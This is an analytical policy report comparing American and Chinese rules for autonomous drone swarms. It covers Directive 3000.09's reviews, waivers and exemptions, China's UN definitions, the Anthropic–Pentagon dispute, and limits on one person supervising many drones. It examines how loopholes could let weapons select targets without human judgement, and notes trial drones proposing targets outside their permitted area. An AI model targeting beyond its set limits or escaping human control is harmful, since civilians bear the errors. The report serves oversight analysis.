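The American lead in combat experience comes partly from companies such as Auterion, Shield AI and Swarmer, which have learned from Ukrainian units. What they learn reaches American forces only if the Pentagon buys their products or gets their data. Skycutter's win suggests that such experience is useful, though one competition is weak evidence. Beskrestnov says that Russian drones use advanced Chinese-made cameras to find and track targets. That gives Chinese manufacturers a chance to learn how their products perform, but the PLA still lacks its own combat footage for training detectors.

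China has a large lead in production, and Hosford adds that it is far ahead in batteries, which determine how far a small drone can fly and how much it can carry. But a million drones is what its factories could make, not what the PLA has received. If an army used 200,000 drones a month, a rate based on the war in Ukraine, a million would last five months, and the 200,000 that Drone Dominance wants by 2027 would last one. Most of Ukraine's drones have no AI features, so high production does not imply much autonomy in China or the United States.

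Target recognition is particularly hard to compare because the two countries disclose different amounts. American drones look worse because an official told a reporter about the pickups, while Chinese television showed a success. Chinese drones may make the same mistake in trials that nobody reports. CETC's institute says that recognising small targets against cluttered backgrounds still needs work, which suggests similar difficulties. Neither the Pentagon nor the reported accounts of Replicator's failed boat tests give an error rate for the American drones. A fair comparison would require the precision and recall of both countries' software on the same footage.

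The number of drones in a test is easy to compare, but it is a poor measure of coordination. China's broadcasts mostly show one maker's drones flying together on a test range and don't establish how many flew at once. The Florida test had only three armed drones, but they carried live explosives and hit three separate targets. Neither country has published a test in which a large group of armed drones lost its radio links, faced real jamming and had to find its targets among civilian traffic.

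## What human role do American and Chinese rules require?

American rules require designers of autonomous weapons to allow for human judgement, and senior officials must approve some of these weapons before the armed forces can use them. The rules do not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. China has told other governments which autonomous weapons it finds unacceptable, but it has not published comparable rules for its own forces.

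The difference is easier to see with three cases:

- Marked target: an operator marks one truck on a screen, and a drone steers itself into it.
- Proposed targets: a group of drones searches an area and proposes targets, and a person approves or rejects each one.
- Marked area: an operator draws a box on a map, and a group of drones attacks any armoured vehicle it finds there in the next half hour.

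### When has an operator selected a target?

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy rather than a law, so the department can change it without asking Congress. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is nine pages longer. According to Breaking Defense, the revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to help with reviews, but no major new limits. Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called it "not a major policy change". He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

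The directive separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. A weapon that can select and attack targets by itself counts as autonomous, even if a supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a single vehicle or a "specific target group", such as the six tanks beside a bridge. An order to attack any T-72 doesn't qualify, because it names a type of target rather than a specific group.

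Sometimes a weapon's category depends on how people use it. The directive counts a missile that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew fires it so that only the selected targets will probably be in view when its seeker switches on. Suppose a scout reports a tank column and a drone needs ten minutes to reach the road. In that time a truck at 60 kilometres an hour could drive ten kilometres and end up in front of the drone's camera. The longer the flight, the less convincing the claim that the operator selected whatever the drone hits, but the directive sets no time limit.

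It also entirely excludes some equipment, including mines, cyber tools, unarmed drones and munitions that a person guides by hand. It applies only to the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and that the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

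The directive's central sentence requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive never defines "appropriate". The Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, noted in 2023 that the revision had again left the phrase unexplained. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity from 2012.

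The American government has explained the phrase elsewhere, in a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes in its primer. It calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. It also says that judgement does not require manual control of the weapon, only broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. On this reading, the operator who draws a box on the map may be exercising enough judgement by choosing the place, time and kind of target, without seeing any of the vehicles.

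Some flexibility is reasonable, because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop incoming missiles, while a commander who plans to bomb a building may have days. A single rule would be either impossible for the crew to follow or far too lax for the commander. But the directive gives no examples of too little judgement, which it could have done while still allowing for these differences.

A more concrete requirement is that a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions. In the June round of Swarm Forge, some drones proposed pickup trucks outside their area of operations as targets. Attacking those trucks without further instructions would have broken this rule, however well the drones recognised vehicles.

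The weapon's controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected emergent behaviour. The last requirement matters for swarms because Swarm Forge asks companies for emergent behaviour.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires the armed forces to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. An under secretary oversees minimum standards of reliability, so the Pentagon may have figures it doesn't publish. A reader can't tell from the directive alone whether a detector whose reports are right 32 percent of the time, or 78 percent, would be good enough for an armed drone.

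### Six approvals, or a waiver

American rules require two senior reviews for most autonomous weapons meant for attack. Before formal development, the weapon must be approved by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest American officer. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check whether the design allows for human judgement, whether it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and whether lawyers have reviewed it.

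Four groups of weapons do not need these reviews:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against attacks that come too fast or in too large numbers. They may select only objects such as missiles.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against objects.
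- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for bases and crewed vehicles, because it does not require the attack to be urgent or the weapon to intercept anything. A Pentagon lawyer could perhaps argue that a drone that destroys a jammer truck is defending the rest of its swarm. The truck is an object, though it probably has people in it. Reviewers may well reject this argument, but the exemption's wording does not clearly rule it out.

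None of the exemptions lets an autonomous weapon select people as its targets without a review. But the directive doesn't ban such a weapon, and the three officials could approve it.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the four reviewing officials asks. Designers would still have to allow for human judgement, but these officials would not have to check that they had. The Deputy Secretary directly supervises the new manager for unmanned systems, whose job is to get drones to the troops quickly. The Deputy Secretary is therefore partly responsible for the programme that would benefit from a waiver.

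Swarm Forge can hold trials without the second review because tests and exercises do not count as fielding. Giving a swarm to a unit for operational use is fielding, even if the swarm is officially a prototype. A company that builds an autonomous swarm would need the approvals before that handover, and Swarm Forge aims to have tested swarms ready in 90 days.

A weapon also needs new approval if its software, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. This rule is hard to apply to the requested drones, whose target classes can change during a mission. An operator can change the intended targets within seconds by adding pickup trucks to the list. The officials could approve every possible class in advance, but they would then have to judge how well the software recognises each one.

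### The three cases under American rules

The drone that steers itself to a marked truck is semi-autonomous under the directive, which lets software perform functions such as terminal guidance if the operator decides which target to attack. The drone does not need senior review, but the ordinary testing and legal checks still apply.

The group that proposes targets is also semi-autonomous, because the directive expressly allows software to find and identify possible targets and show them to an operator. But this holds only if the drones have no mode in which they attack without an operator's approval. If a unit can switch off the approval step, the drones can also operate autonomously and need the senior reviews, even if their users intend to leave that step on.

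The group of drones that attacks any armoured vehicle in a marked area is autonomous, because "any armoured vehicle" is a type of target, not a specific group of vehicles. It would still be autonomous if a supervisor had a stop button. None of the exemptions applies, because the drones are attacking rather than defending. The armed forces could still use the drones lawfully if the officials approved them twice, or if the Deputy Secretary waived the reviews.

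### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what American forces fire at. The Pentagon did not announce the change. Bloomberg News reviewed the document in June and found a new chapter on the future. The chapter describes today's practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates actions, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

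A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the doctrine describes what the armed forces may do later and the official described what they do now. But "always" applies only to "critical operational decisions", and the official didn't explain which decisions are critical. If launching a swarm is critical and choosing each vehicle is not, the statement would allow a swarm to choose its own targets within a marked area. Some American air-defence weapons can already fire on their own under human supervision, so the official's claim about present practice is true of them only if the Pentagon does not count their software as AI.

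The doctrine also warns that reliance on AI creates "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that require unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it does not supply. It tells the forces to avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for following the law of war. It also includes new material on reducing civilian harm. The revision came a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children, though a Joint Staff spokesperson said it was the result of several years of work.

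Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could prevent mistakes. In their example, software could compare a planned target with public maps and flag a possible school for a person to examine. This is a strong argument for AI that checks human decisions but a much weaker one for AI that starts attacks, because a person still examines the warning.

Outsiders cannot easily follow such changes. The new doctrine is unclassified, but the latest version available to the public dates from 2018.

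### Has the directive itself changed?

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. Tan described the update as pending on 24 July, and no new text seems to have been published by mid-November. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or revised the directive without publishing it. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest public one, and it is too early to tell whether the review rules will remain.

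In the memorandum, the White House asks for AI that is reliable and "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The updated directive must also respect the chain of command. The White House accuses competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, but the memorandum does not require "appropriate levels of human judgment" or a person in the loop. A supervisor who watches a swarm and can stop it would seem to meet the definition of control, except over a drone that has lost its radio link, at least until the link returns.

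The White House also wants a yearly review of the directive, which could keep it up to date as software improves. Since 2012 the Pentagon has revised it thoroughly only once. Yearly changes would also let each administration loosen the rules quickly, and would make it harder for companies to predict what they will have to prove by the time a weapon is ready. A classified annex to the memorandum may contain further rules.

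Bondar and Mande of CSIS want the update to cover command software as well as drones. If that software chooses a truck as a target and sends its position to a simple drone, the drone only flies to coordinates, so a reviewer who examines the drone alone will find nothing autonomous. The current definition could already cover both together, since it depends on whether an operator selects the target, not on where the computer is. Stating this clearly would still be useful because different companies often make the drone and the command software.

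### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, supplies the Pentagon's classified networks, and the armed forces used its tools in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed two safeguards, against use in fully autonomous weapons and against mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon then took what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes as unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

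Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position on fully autonomous weapons in a public statement on 26 February. He defined them as weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He objected to using them now, arguing that today's most advanced AI models are not reliable enough, but wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making the technology more reliable.

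Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied publicly that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it was asking only to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes.

Going by these statements, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether a supplier may forbid a use that the law permits, not about a weapon the Pentagon said it wanted to build at once. This matters because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after review. Under "any lawful use", the Pentagon could use a model to select targets in a marked area once officials had approved the system. Anthropic's safeguard would have ruled this out if no person took part in the attack. It is less clear whether drones that someone was watching and could stop would be "fully" autonomous in Amodei's sense.

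Both sides had a reasonable concern. An army cannot easily depend on software whose maker may refuse a mission, and private companies do not answer to voters for how a country defends itself. But a maker may know better than its customer where its software fails, and the Pentagon's rules contain no published error rate that would settle the matter. The dispute probably mattered more for command software than for small attack drones, which are poorly suited to running large language models.

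The June memorandum supported the Pentagon's position. It orders the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on or prevent its use. It also orders the government to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, but allows waivers of up to a year. By 1 October a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline published with C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A ruling on whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier does not necessarily settle whether the technology is reliable enough.

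### What Congress might add

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to turn parts of the directive into law. Its draft of the yearly defence policy bill, finished on 10 June, would prohibit using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The draft uses the same undefined phrase as the directive, which permits autonomous weapons, so it is not clearly the ban that the headline suggests. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

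The bill goes further than the directive in some ways. The Arms Control Association reports that weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would also write existing review rules into law, so a defence secretary could no longer drop them alone.

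It is unclear how a jammed drone could meet these requirements. If manual control must be possible throughout the flight, the bill would rule out many drones that keep operating after losing their link, and that ability is one of the main reasons to make drones autonomous. If an operator only has to be able to intervene while the link works, the requirement no longer applies once jamming starts. Keeping records is also a problem because an attack drone usually destroys its own memory when it explodes. It would have to send its record beforehand, and jamming could block that too.

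Enforcing a rule also takes people. The bill makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

None of this was law by 17 November 2026, when Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) summarised the state of the bill. The House had passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212. In the Senate, a vote to start debate failed 50 to 46 because it needed 60 votes. Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. The June text is therefore the committee's proposal and may not be the final wording. If Congress passes nothing by 3 January 2027, both bills expire.

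That might only delay the provisions. They closely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee that writes the next defence bill.

### China's five features

China's best-known definition comes from a position paper that it submitted in April 2018 to the UN experts who discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon by five features:

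1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: no person intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

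If a weapon must meet all five conditions, as the list implies, very few could qualify. A drone that someone can recall fails the third. One designed to attack armoured vehicles but not buses fails the fourth, because it is meant to distinguish between targets. Most drones also fail the fifth, because they don't learn in flight.

A ban on weapons with all five features would prohibit very little that armies want or may lawfully use. Even the later versions of Russia's V2U without a radio would fall outside the definition if they searched for particular kinds of target and did not learn during the mission. A weapon that killed regardless of target would already be illegal, because the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks.

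In the same month, China's delegation said that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, pointed out that the PLA Air Force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms that same day. The contest is compatible with the proposed ban because China's definition of fully autonomous weapons excludes swarms that people can stop.

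### Acceptable and unacceptable weapons

China clarified its position in 2022 in another paper for the Geneva talks, which divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. China wants states to prohibit the unacceptable weapons, which have the same five features. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control. People must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must follow the rules of war. Those rules require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions.

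A drone that distinguishes targets and does not learn, but cannot be stopped, fits neither category. It fails the test for acceptable weapons but lacks some of the features that define unacceptable ones. The table adds such a drone as a fourth case.

| Case | Directive 3000.09 | China's five features | China's test for acceptable weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked target | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Outside the definition, because a person chose the target | Passes while the operator can call the drone off |
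| Proposed targets | Semi-autonomous, no senior review unless there is an autonomous mode | Outside, because a person approves each attack | Passes if the person can also halt the drones |
| Marked area, with a working link | Autonomous, two senior reviews or a waiver | Outside, because a person can stop the drones | Probably passes if the attack follows the law |
| Marked area, link lost | The same, and the drones must respect limits of time and place | Outside, because the drones look for one kind of target and do not learn | Fails, because nobody can suspend the drones |

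The last column is based on a literal reading of "at any time". On that reading, even the drone that steers itself to a marked truck would fail the requirement once a jammer cut its link, and so would an ordinary missile that nobody can recall after launch. China probably doesn't mean to call all such missiles unacceptable. It may not regard them as autonomous weapons, because a person chose the target, but then its rule for acceptable weapons does not cover them.

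The claim by CETC's engineers that their swarm can complete a mission without a signal or human control is harder to reconcile with the 2022 paper. The broadcast doesn't make clear what they meant. The swarm would fail China's own test if the drones select targets while nobody can reach them, but there may be no conflict if a person has already approved an attack on a command vehicle and the drones only finish it.

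### What binds the PLA?

In its papers for the UN, China describes what it would like a treaty to contain, but not what a Chinese officer must do before launching a swarm. China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders don't know which officials review an autonomous weapon, whether some weapons are exempt or who may grant an exception. The PLA may have detailed rules that it keeps secret.

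China has joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges its members to examine whether using a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its directive requires a legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A reviewer in either country could find a drone unlawful because it cannot distinguish targets well enough, though China does not normally publish the results of its reviews. Neither duty requires a person to approve each attack.

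Besides the Chinese defence leaders' promise of human control over weapons, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is important, but it does not cover swarms of small drones with ordinary explosives.

The articles in PLA Daily are better evidence of what officers think than of what the rules require. Their complaints about having to ask for approval at every level suggest that commanders tightly control the use of force in practice. But if an order allowed a machine to select targets within a marked area, commanders could tightly control the decision to issue that order and still have no control over the choice of each target.

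### Which rules leave more room?

The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons broadly enough to include supervised ones, and allows them if senior officials approve. China would ban only a category so narrow that almost no weapons fit it, and allows the rest if they stay under human control.

China says people must be able to suspend an acceptable autonomous weapon at any time. As written, this is stricter than anything the American directive requires of an approved attack drone, which may keep operating without a communications link if it stays within the intended limits of time and place. Taken literally, the Chinese rule would also remove much of the protection against jamming that makes autonomy attractive, which is a reason to doubt that the PLA would apply it in a war. Nobody outside China can check whether the PLA has adopted the rule, but outsiders can read the American directive, see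 its exemptions and ask whether the reviews took place.

American critics make a fair case that the directive's flexible wording and its waiver could permit almost any weapon. Human Rights Watch adds that the directive allows exports, which would end the United States' exclusive control over the weapons. Such sales need approval under existing rules, but the directive cannot guarantee that a foreign army will train its operators or respect the same limits. The government argues that different weapons need different levels of human judgement, which justifies a flexible standard but not the failure to give the public a single example of what that standard forbids.

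In its 2018 paper, China answers the charge that its definition is too narrow by warning that fixing conclusions before a full discussion could hold back the development of AI. This concern has some merit, since the same vision software can steer an ambulance drone or an armed one. But states can restrict a weapon without restricting research on cameras and neural networks, and they could regulate the marked-area case without waiting for machines that evolve beyond human expectations.

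Neither the directive nor the two Chinese papers limit how many drones one person may supervise. The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, but a display that meets this requirement for one drone may not meet it for 96. Testing would have to determine whether it does. The directive also sets no number of targets per minute above which reviewers must refuse approval.

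## Can one person keep meaningful control over many drones?

Directive 3000.09 and China's two papers on autonomous weapons set no limit on how many drones one person may direct. The demand for meaningful human control might imply one, because a person has limited time to understand each attack. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a dispute about British policy.

In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence wrote that once a drone could search for a type of target and report it to a supervisor, letting it fire by itself would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. The government later promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. In Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group of that name objected that the promise was too vague, because somebody sets a few limits for even the most autonomous weapon. It called for meaningful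 human control over individual attacks, with three requirements:

- Information: the operator and planners know enough about the target area, why the system suggests a particular object, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do there.
- Action: a person starts the attack by a deliberate act.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

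In Article 36's view, one attack can include several objects, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need a person's timely attention. Many people talk about meaningful control without mentioning individual attacks. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that the term could then mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. A commander who can recall a swarm of 96 drones has control in the first sense, even if nobody has looked at any of the targets.

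### How much control is enough?

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group of experts, wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a quick way to abort the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that people have rarely had this much control in war. Catapult crews lacked a perfect view of the target area, and nobody can stop a rock after throwing it. Fighter pilots may have only seconds to decide, and soldiers who storm a room have fractions of a second.

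A paper published by the think tank CNAS (2015) sets out a three-part standard for meaningful human control. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. Good design, testing and training must give operators effective control. CNAS took no position on whether the concept was useful or whether states should adopt it.

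Horowitz and Scharre also describe a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light bulb goes on. The person acts but has no meaningful control. In a briefing for British MPs, Article 36 (2015) likewise wrote that control must be more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction. The two sides therefore agree that pressing a button on cue is not enough, but disagree about how much more a person needs. The fighter pilot is a weak comparison for someone directing a swarm, because a pilot usually decides about one or two aircraft, not dozens of targets in a row.

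In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) look beyond the moment of attack to everyone who designs, commands or operates a weapon, and propose two conditions for meaningful human control.

The first is tracking, which means the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. If a commander would call off an attack because children are present, their presence must change the system's behavior. The system must also respond to the right features. In one of their examples, image software learned to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it did so by detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures. A drone's detector could likewise score well on a test range by relying on irrelevant features.

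The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Under these conditions, a person may approve every attack and still lack control, and a swarm could be under control even when it attacks without fresh approval. Control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who tries to gain an advantage by knowingly using a drone that cannot follow the law of war has meaningful control and is responsible for an unlawful attack.

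### Six seconds for each target

If each of the 96 drones in China's Atlas system proposes one target within ten minutes, one person has 600 / 96 = 6.25 seconds for each target. With the 200 drones that Chinese television described, the person has 3 seconds.

An operator can probably check in six seconds whether a picture shows a tank or a tractor, but that is too little time to also examine the house next to the vehicle, compare the position with a map of schools and look for signs of surrender. The table shows how many people a unit would need in order to spend 30 seconds on each proposal.

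| Proposals in ten minutes | Time for each with one person | People needed at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 seconds | 1 |
| 48 | 12.5 seconds | 3 |
| 96 | 6.25 seconds | 5 |
| 200 | 3 seconds | 10 |

Even ten people is a small crew for 200 drones. At three to six people per strike, 96 simultaneous strikes with hand-flown drones would take 288 to 576 people. An army that automated the flying and had five people check the targets would save nearly as many people as one that left the checking to a single person. The shortage of operators is therefore a poor reason to leave all approvals to one person, though it is a good reason to automate the flying.

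The table is somewhat optimistic, because it assumes that proposals arrive evenly and people never pause. If proposals arrive at random, some have to wait while the operator checks others. Over a long period, the average wait is

wait = *ρs* / (2(1 − *ρ*))

Here *s* is the time for one check and *ρ* is the share of time the operator is busy. With 30 seconds per check and 15 proposals every ten minutes, the operator is busy 75 percent of the time and the average wait is 45 seconds. With 18 proposals, the average wait triples to 135 seconds, long enough for a truck at 60 kilometres an hour to travel more than two kilometres. One person can therefore handle fewer than 20 proposals in ten minutes if the targets are moving.

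Approving targets in groups can save time. If the 96 targets form twelve columns of eight vehicles, the operator has 50 seconds for each column. Article 36's definition allows group approval if each column counts as one attack. But this saves time only if what the operator learns about one vehicle also holds for the others. Eight tanks driving in a line probably belong to the same army, but eight vehicles in different streets may be unrelated, and checking them separately again leaves 6.25 seconds for each.

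### Approving a mission instead of a target

An operator could also approve a whole mission before launch, such as attacking any armoured vehicle in a marked area during the next half hour. The operator then decides before anyone has seen the vehicles, and has to judge what kinds of vehicle will probably enter the area, how often the software will mistake one for another, and whether that risk is acceptable.

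Some weapons already work this way. Article 36 mentions munitions that use sensors to find vehicles and ship guns that shoot down missiles. The legal argument for these weapons is that operators understand the sensor and control where or for how long it operates.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants limits on what types of target an autonomous weapon can attack and on where and for how long it can operate, along with rules for human supervision. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, proposes a similar test of time, geography and discernment. Each kind of limit prevents only some mistakes.

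| Limit | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Only tanks | Attacks on pickups that the software recognises as pickups | Attacks on a tractor that the software takes for a tank, or on a tank whose crew is surrendering |
| One square kilometre | Attacks in the next village | Attacks on civilians who enter the area |
| Ten minutes | Attacks based on hour-old information | Mistakes because of changes within the ten minutes |
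| A person who can stop the drones | Further attacks after a visible mistake | The first mistake, or any mistake after the link fails |

A simple model shows how much the first three limits could help. Let *f* be the share of harmless vehicles that the software wrongly flags, *d* the number of harmless vehicles per square kilometre at the start, and *q* the number that enter per minute. If the drones attack everything they flag in an area *A* during a time *T*, the expected number of wrong attacks is

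*f* × (*dA* + *qT*)

The table uses a false-alarm rate of 2 percent and invented traffic figures. The edge of town has 50 harmless vehicles per square kilometre, and five more arrive each minute. Open country has one harmless vehicle for every two square kilometres, and another arrives every ten minutes.

| Place | Area | Time | Harmless vehicles | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of town | 4 km² | 30 minutes | 350 | 7 |
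| Edge of town | 1 km² | 10 minutes | 100 | 2 |
| Open country | 4 km² | 30 minutes | 5 | 0.1 |

Tighter limits on area and time help at the edge of town, but choosing an emptier place helps much more. The model also shows that a person must know the traffic and the software's error rate to approve a mission responsibly. A reconnaissance drone could count the traffic beforehand, though the count would be useless if a column of refugees then came down the road. The error rate must come from tests on similar ground, and it no longer applies if the software changes its confidence threshold during the flight. The model doesn't count civilians near a real tank, so the true harm could be greater.

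Supervision helps less when attacks follow one another quickly. If the 96 drones attack at an even rate over ten minutes and the supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, about three more attacks happen in that time. With 200 drones, the number is six or seven. When jamming cuts the link, only limits loaded before launch still work.

Approving a mission can therefore make up for an operator's lack of time to check each target when the area is nearly empty, the targets are distinctive and the mission is short. In a town, the operator still needs to check each target, because no plausible limit on the mission's area or duration would be an adequate substitute.

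### One commander and a hundred robots

Engineers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can supervise well, which depends heavily on what the machines need from that person. The best field evidence comes from OFFSET, the American programme for directing swarms in cities. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight*, the programme held six field experiments of increasing difficulty.

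Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of a "swarm commander" who used a virtual-reality display to direct more than 100 robots, most of them drones, at an army training site built like a town. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says she collected data over about ten days. She asked the commander about workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, and sensors on the commander's body provided a second measure. Software combined five components of workload into one estimate.

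The estimate often rose above the overload threshold, usually for three to five minutes in stressful situations. One of these situations occurred on a day when the wind reached 29 miles an hour. The commander still completed the missions and told Adams afterwards that it had never become impossible to continue.

The commander chose a prepared "play" in the software, adjusted it and sent it to many robots at once, rather than steering each robot individually. The plays are named after the moves a quarterback chooses in American football. The commander's workload rose during the adjustment and fell once the play was under way. Launching a finished mission plan barely affected workload. The drones also arranged their own replacements when their batteries ran low.

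Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* summarises the result with the word "absolutely". That is fair for giving robots tasks and watching their progress, but Adams describes no test in which the commander had to judge individual targets. A few minutes of overload do little harm if robots are scouting buildings and can carry on alone. But if a target proposal arrived every 6.25 seconds, 29 to 48 would pile up during three to five minutes of overload. Adams also helped to build the system she studied, and results from its trained commander may not hold for an ordinary soldier.

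A swarm said to be controlled by one person can also depend on a larger crew. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that divided the human work into five roles. The commander set the objectives and the plan but did not directly command the swarm. A separate operator turned the plan into tactics, and others looked after the robots and the work in the field. This division would also suit target approval, because the person checking a target would not have to monitor batteries and wind at the same time.

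Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how an operator's workload changes when a swarm suddenly grows or shrinks. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip. The participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

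In the first study, 16 people watched 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. These changes barely affected accuracy. People found a given number of drones somewhat harder after a slightly larger group than after a slightly smaller one, as if the earlier effort had lingered. In the second study, 18 people watched 8 to 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16. After increases of eight or more, people were less accurate than with an unchanged swarm of the same size.

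A second Atlas launcher would add 48 drones at once, three times the largest jump in the study. But the result may not apply directly to a real swarm. Hunt and colleagues note that software can do most such monitoring, and real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with unexpected problems. The sample was also small, and no participant had to decide whether to attack. Still, the study suggests that testers should assess operators while a swarm loses or gains drones, as it would in combat.

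### When people trust the software too much

More time helps only if people use it to check the system's output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. They warn that this bias weakens a user's ability to keep meaningful control of the system.

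Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite the Patriot accidents of 2003 as an example of automation bias. During the Iraq war, the American air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, killing three people. Its automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe had partly failed, and the units normally relied on the automated settings. Human and machine errors combined, so the accidents do not prove that people would have done better alone. But each involved only one aircraft, so this kind of failure can happen even when an operator does not have dozens of targets to handle.

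Horowitz and Kahn studied trust in automated advice with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants identified aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. People's reliance on the adviser also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

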